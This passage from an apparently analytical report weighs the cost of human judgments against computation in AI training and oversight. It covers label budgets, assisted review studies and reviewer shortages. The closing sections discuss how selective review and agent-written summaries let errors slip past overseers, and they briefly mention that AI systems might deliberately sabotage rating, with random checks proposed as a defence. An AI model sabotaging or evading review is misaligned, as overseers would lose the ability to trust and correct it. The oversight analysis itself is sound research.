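| | Almost entirely active | 20% | 1.43 | 1.13 |
| Warfarin, 400 patients | Conventional | 100% | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| | RFAN | 100% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| | Almost entirely active | 20% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
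| COVID-19, 400 patients | Conventional | 100% | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| | RFAN | 88% | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| | Almost entirely active | 12% | 0.59 | 0.36 |

The almost entirely active design learned who should get the treatment about as well as RFAN did. On warfarin, its dosing rule would have scored 0.75 on average and 0.57 in the worst-off group. But it randomized only its first ten patients, too few to pass the test reliably, so in most of its trials the rule could not be used even though it was good.

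RFAN's clearest gain was for the worst-off group, and its average gains were small. On COVID-19, its average score was lower than the conventional trial's because one of the eight simulated trials failed the test. The worst-off group's gain in the COVID-19 trials could also have been due to chance. The warfarin results come from only five runs.

The main drawback is lower statistical power. If the blood-pressure trial from the earlier section used only the first half of its 380 patients for the test, its chance of detecting the drug's effect would fall from 90% to 63%. To keep the 90%, it would have to randomize all 380 and then also run the adaptive stage. Most of RFAN's simulated trials still passed because the simulated effects were large enough to detect with few patients. In a smaller simulation with 100 patients, 85% passed when RFAN switched halfway, and 95% when it used O'Brien-Fleming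 looks to decide when to switch.

The simulations also assumed that outcomes arrive immediately and that researchers can choose from a large pool of willing patients. In the adaptive stage, the version in the table gives each patient the treatment the model currently recommends, so similar patients may have no chance of getting the other one. A version that kept random assignment did almost as well on warfarin, with scores of 0.75 and 0.56, and would produce data that is easier to analyse statistically.

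Trials can also use a more modest form of adaptation from active testing. Li and Simchi-Levi's designs use early batches to estimate which treatment has more variable outcomes, then assign more people to that treatment. If the standard deviations are 10 and 20, assigning two-thirds of participants to the more variable treatment requires 10% fewer people than an even split for the same precision. They tested their designs on data from an evaluation of AI medical assistants.

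### Where the analogy fails

An annotator can judge the same pair twice, and three annotators can each judge it once. If each is independently right 75% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. A patient who has recovered on one treatment, however, can't go back and try the other from the same starting point. Crossover trials give each patient both treatments in turn, but they suit only stable conditions and treatments whose effects wear off. Most trials therefore have to compare different people, so random assignment matters much more in trials than in annotation.

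Labels are also much easier to buy in parallel than trial outcomes. A developer can get answers sooner by hiring more annotators. A trial can recruit faster by adding hospitals, but each outcome still takes as long as before, so by the time results arrive, fewer patients are left whose treatment can change. A developer that finds its batches too large can make the next one smaller, although this leaves some annotators idle.

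Finally, a drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a language model's responses change during training. LURE assumes a fixed pool of items and a fixed model to evaluate. A selection probability recorded in an early round applies only to the outputs available then, so it can't correct for kinds of output the model started producing later. A random slice goes out of date for the same reason. Collecting a new slice of 1,000 comparisons after each of the 313 rounds in DeepMind's test would cost about $156,500, more than the $90,000 saved by choosing the questions. Collecting five slices at planned points would cost $2,500.

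## How the balance shifts as models grow and reviewers become scarcer

Most of the calculations so far assume a model with a few billion parameters and answers that someone can judge in about a minute. Many AI systems now work for an hour or more on one task and produce a long report or a working program. Each output then takes more computation to produce and more human time to judge, and fewer people are able to judge it. But larger models may need fewer judgments. These four trends have opposing effects, so it helps to estimate each one separately.

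### Computation per candidate answer

A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it writes, so

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens per candidate × candidates

The table compares two made-up projects, a chatbot and an agent that writes reports. In both, the model writes sixteen candidates for each human judgment, on chips that do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour. Each judgment takes one minute and costs $0.50 for the chatbot, and takes half an hour of an expert's time at $150 an hour for the agent.

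| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9 billion | 1 trillion |
| Tokens per candidate | 500 | 50,000 |
| Operations for 16 candidates | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chip time | 0.36 seconds | 67 minutes |
| Cost of computation | $0.0002 | $2.22 |
| Cost of the judgment | $0.50 | $75 |
| Computation's share of the total | 0.04% | 2.9% |

The agent's computation costs about 11,000 times as much as the chatbot's, while the judgment costs only 150 times as much. Computation is still much cheaper than the expert, but its share of the bill is about 70 times larger. If we count all the computation as selection cost, the break-even rule requires a data efficiency of 1.0004 for the chatbot and 1.03 for the agent.

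The agent's figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Many very large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which would lower the cost. But chips often generate text much less efficiently than assumed here, and agents also have to read web pages, files and their own earlier work. If the true cost were $22, computation would be 23% of the total, and selection would need a data efficiency of about 1.3 to break even. Some of the methods in earlier sections wouldn't reach that.

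### Do falling prices cancel this out?

Suppose the price of computation fell tenfold and nothing else changed. The agent's sixteen reports would cost $0.22, or 0.3% of the total. That is still about seven times the chatbot's share at the original price. When computation is a small part of the bill, its share changes by roughly

growth in operations / (fall in price × growth in the cost of a judgment)

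where a tenfold fall in price counts as 10. Going from the chatbot to the agent, the price would have to fall by a factor of 74 to keep the share constant.

Real prices give a partial test. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' work with that of experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Its cost ratios imply these costs for the models, based on an average human cost of $361 per task.

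| Model | Cost per deliverable | Share of comparisons won against a professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.07 | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | $0.29 | 29.1% |
| o3 | $0.75 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | $0.76 | 39.0% |

GPT-5 cost about 11 times as much per task as the older GPT-4o. This comparison uses actual charges, so it reflects any price cuts between the two. An expert's review cost $86, so the model's cost rose from 0.08% to 0.9% of the cost of reviewing its work. However, o3 and GPT-5 cost almost the same, so better models don't always cost more to run.

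### What AI companies spend on labels

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that, across the industry, data labelling in 2024 cost 3.1 times as much as the computation for training leading models. They added up the estimated revenues of labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox, and divided the total by the reported computing costs of models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3.

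The revenue total covers all of the labelling companies' customers, while the computing total covers only the final training runs of selected models. Zhu and Kang acknowledge leaving out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. If a developer's experiments and failed runs used three times as much computation as its final run, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 0.8. Counting labelling by the developers' own staff, which the estimate also leaves out, would raise the ratio.

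Their growth figures are harder to believe. They report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, largely because of Mercor, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. But Mercor's reported rise from $1 million to $100 million in annual revenue is small compared with the roughly $870 million that Scale AI alone earned in 2024, so it couldn't have multiplied the industry's total by anything like 88. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates.

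Zhu and Kang also give two examples of individual models, but both depend on an assumed price of $100 per label. Training MiniMax-M1 took about $500,000 of computation and 140,000 examples, which would have cost $14 million to label at that price, or 28 times as much as the computation. Labeling would have cost less than the computation at any price below about $3.57 per example. For SkyRL-SQL, a small database-query model trained on 600 examples with $360 of computation, that threshold is $0.60.

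The estimate is good evidence that labelling is a major expense, but weak evidence that it exceeds computing costs. It is also hard to update. Scale AI expected sales of $2 billion in 2025, but one company's forecast is little help in estimating the ratio of labelling to computing costs. Zhu and Kang recommend that organisations that track AI spending also start tracking the cost of human data.

### Do larger models need fewer labels?

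Labels can teach a model something new or indicate which of its existing abilities to use. If a model has already learned the answers, a few examples may be enough to specify the task, and larger models have usually learned more.

Mallen and Belrose, who studied how to split a budget between weak and correct labels, tested this on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Using 256 or 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but it brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts.

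Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence. GPT-4o-mini had already gone through further training that may have made exam questions easy for it, and OpenAI's service may include its own optimisations. The test questions also had known answers. A larger model may be more accurate about medicine, but somebody still has to ask a particular patient which of two sound explanations they prefer.

Using far fewer labels might not lower the total cost. Going from 1,024 labels to 16 is a 64-fold reduction, but each judgment of the agent's reports costs 150 times as much as a judgment of the chatbot's answers.

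The number of human judgments needed also depends on how well a system identifies which of its outputs need checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's outputs and 29.6% of the other's. For 10,000 outputs, that is a difference of 960 reviews, which would cost $72,000 at $75 each.

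### Does more preference data still help?

Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues, which found that large increases in preference data brought insignificant gains with existing RLHF methods. The gains from the Asghari team's online method suggest that part of the problem is how developers collect and use the data.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fixed budget is better spent on human or AI-generated feedback. They trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on either human comparisons, at an estimated $1.30 each, or AI-generated ones, at one to two cents each. An AI judge then compared each trained model's responses with reference responses.

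AI-generated data brought most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off or made the models slightly worse. Human data for general helpfulness barely helped at budgets up to $1,000, which buys only 769 comparisons. At $13,000, it overtook the best result from AI data for two of the three models. For summarisation, it never caught up. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B, at first got worse with human data:

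| Human comparisons | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

More human data still helped these models, but the first 6,000 comparisons only returned this one to its starting level. At the $13,000 budget, mixing human and AI data generally did worse than using only the better of the two.

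However, the experiment changed the responses as well as who judged them. The models first learned to imitate the preferred responses, and the human summarisation data dates from 2020, so part of the gap probably reflects better writing by newer AI systems. The AI judge might also favour AI-generated data. It agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other, but that check covered only 50 comparisons per task. Having people label the new AI-written responses would show how much the human judgments themselves add.

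### How long experts take to review long outputs

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paying a person to label a TikTok comment cost about eight cents. In *GDPval*, reviewing one piece of professional work cost $86, about a thousand times as much. The review took an average of 109 minutes, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch.

Patwardhan and colleagues use these times to estimate how much work an AI model saves. An expert lets the model try once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

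expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task

For GPT-5, this gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the work is only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that even a perfect model with the same running and review times would make the work at most 3.6 times as fast. As models improve, experts spend less time redoing work, and review takes up most of the remaining time.

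Agents also leave a long record of how they reached their results. *Atlas* (2026) reports that research agents' runs lasted 84 minutes on average and contained 170 artifacts, many of them retrieved papers. A reviewer who spent one minute on each artifact would need almost three hours. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a theoretical framework in which human effort grows in proportion to the amount of work when software can't check the output. This suggests that a fixed amount of review won't be enough for longer tasks.

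Colleagues do some of this work. In a survey reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of respondents said they handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, and spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code-review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

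### How much time AI assistance saves

The most encouraging result comes from courts. In Los Angeles, attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request for a default judgment against someone who hasn't responded to a debt claim, and the files average 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each legal requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the original documents. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. The gains were largest for requirements that involved a lot of searching.

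In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) got a less clear result when 12 people judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Their interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. With it, people who correctly spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds instead of 271, but overall accuracy hardly changed.

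Results vary widely across other studies. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested a better display of agent runs with eight people. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) asked radiologists how long they took to read scans and write reports. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) had three physicians review AI-written drafts. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) gave 18 people AI-generated labels to correct as they divided videos into segments.

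| Task | Change in time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking court files | 25.9% less | 6.0% better |
| Judging an agent's answers | 233 to 221 seconds | 73% to 77%, no clear difference |
| Finding facts in agent runs | 145 to 90 seconds | 80% to 93% |
| Reading CT scans and writing reports | 26 to 13 minutes, as reported by radiologists | Not tested |
| Reviewing reports on chronic illness | None | Not tested |
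| Dividing videos into segments | Median 35% less | Not tested, but people's answers became more alike |

The physicians considered the drafts about as good as their own but saved no review time, because they were still responsible for checking everything. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also found no time saving when language models suggested labels for subjective tasks, although the assisted annotators had an extra question to answer.

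The court study is the best evidence that assistance can save time without lowering accuracy. A 25.9% cut in time per judgment saves as much expert time as a selection method with a data efficiency of 1.35. Combining the assistant with a selection method that halves the number of judgments would cut expert time by a factor of 2.7. But the students had more time than court staff, and nobody has shown that the saving carries over to 50,000-token agent reports. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence it uses on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods.

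### Does assistance stretch judgment or replace it?

People who favour assistance argue that experts waste much of their time searching. If software finds the relevant page, the expert can spend the time deciding what it means. Critics worry that people will stop checking an assistant that is usually right. Both effects can make a review faster, so timing reviews isn't enough to tell them apart.

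Lijo's model of checking separates them. Suppose a share q of drafts contains a defect, and finding a defect takes κ minutes on average. Repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it causes c minutes of work later. If the chance of finding a defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), the best checking time is

V = κ × ln(q/q*), where q* = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q*, checking isn't worth the time. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q* is 0.85%. The table applies the model to drafts, 10% of which are defective.

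| Reviewer | Minutes of checking | Drafts with a missed defect |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true error rate | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| Thinks the drafts are ten times as reliable as they are | 0.8 | 8.5% |
| Knows the true error rate and finds defects twice as fast | 7.9 | 0.42% |

An assistant that helps people find defects saves time and improves the result. One that only makes people more trusting saves even more time at first, but adds an average of 33.5 minutes per draft once we count the later damage. The model also predicts that a more accurate AI system makes review faster without reducing missed defects, until its error rate falls below q*. This prediction assumes that reviewers choose their checking time rationally and that each draft has at most one important defect.

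Lijo tested part of the model with AI reviewers checking figures in financial briefs. When the instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test shows how the mechanism can work, but doesn't measure how people behave.

Studies of people give critics some support. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, when participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The sample was small, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes similar behaviour in a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular problems.

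What the assistant shows raters seems to matter a great deal. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, quoted evidence helped less experienced raters, while the AI's reasoning and verdict misled them. Opposing arguments from the same AI system didn't mislead raters, but they didn't help when the AI was right either, possibly because raters ignored them. Asghari and colleagues suggest that people could check an AI-written explanation of why one response is better. The fact-checking results are a reason to test this proposal carefully, because a persuasive explanation is the kind of help that misled raters.

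### When few people are able to judge

Training new experts takes months, even when a project has the money. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that new annotators needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy at describing videos. The researchers call this the main obstacle to a larger dataset. At an assumed $20 an hour for full-time work, training one person would cost about $5,200 to $10,400. That adds $0.26 to $0.52 per judgment if the person makes 20,000 judgments, or $2.60 to $5.20 if they make 2,000. Active learning reduces this cost only if it lets the project train fewer people.

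For the hardest tasks, there may be nobody to train as a reviewer. Yin and colleagues expect experts to specialise more narrowly as problems get harder, so their method uses specialists who can only rule answers out.

A shortage also makes an expert's time worth more than their wage. Suppose a project needs 20,000 half-hour judgments and can find only ten qualified people, each free for ten hours a week. The work would take 100 weeks. If active learning needed only a tenth as many judgments, as in Google DeepMind's test, the work would take ten weeks. That test used simulated judgments of much shorter answers, so ten weeks is optimistic. But even halving the number of judgments would save almost a year.

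Long agent runs make it harder to choose questions one at a time. In the robot example, the computer could prepare the next question during the five minutes a person took to answer. But when an agent run takes 84 minutes and a review takes half an hour, an expert who waited for a new run after every answer would be idle for most of the day. A project can prepare many runs in advance, but those runs will come from an older version of the model.

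AI reviewers could fill some of the gap. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points a human reviewer had raised, about the same share as a second human (25.8%). About a quarter of the AI's points had no counterpart in the human reviews. However, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for pairs of people. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore looks more useful than replacing the panel with several AI reviewers.

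People may already be reviewing software less closely. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that code changes written by agents spend less time in review and attract fewer comments. Often the only person who looks at a change is the one who asked the agent to write it. That counts as independent review only if we treat the agent, rather than the person, as the author.

### Choosing what people see also chooses what they miss

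When a learner chooses what people review, nobody sees the mistakes it makes confidently. More than half of the AI's errors in the fact-checking study went unseen this way. The problem becomes more serious as reviews get more expensive, because the obvious safeguard, reviewing a random sample, becomes expensive too.

Suppose an agent writes 10,000 reports, 100 of which contain a serious error. The learner selects 500 for review, and experts find 60 of the errors. The other 40 are among the 9,500 unselected reports, a rate of 0.42%. Experts would need to check about 710 of those reports at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At $75 per report, that would cost about $53,000, compared with $37,500 for the selected reports. At $0.50 per judgment, it would cost $355.

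To use less expert time, the project could have a different AI model examine the unselected reports and send the suspicious ones to experts. This would catch mistakes that only the first model makes, but AI reviewers' mistakes overlap, so some would probably get past both. People would still need to check some reports at random, and the project could use those checks to estimate how many errors both models miss.

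Each report is also selective, because the agent's summary directs the reader to some steps and leaves others out. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, the interface put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Reviewers could also examine a few randomly chosen steps in full. If one of a run's 170 artifacts is faulty, checking ten at random has a 6% chance of finding it. Over 100 such runs, reviewers would find about six faults, enough to show that the summaries can't be trusted. Jain and colleagues add that future AI systems might deliberately sabotage the rating process. Random checks would also help against sabotage, as long as the system can't predict which steps people will examine.
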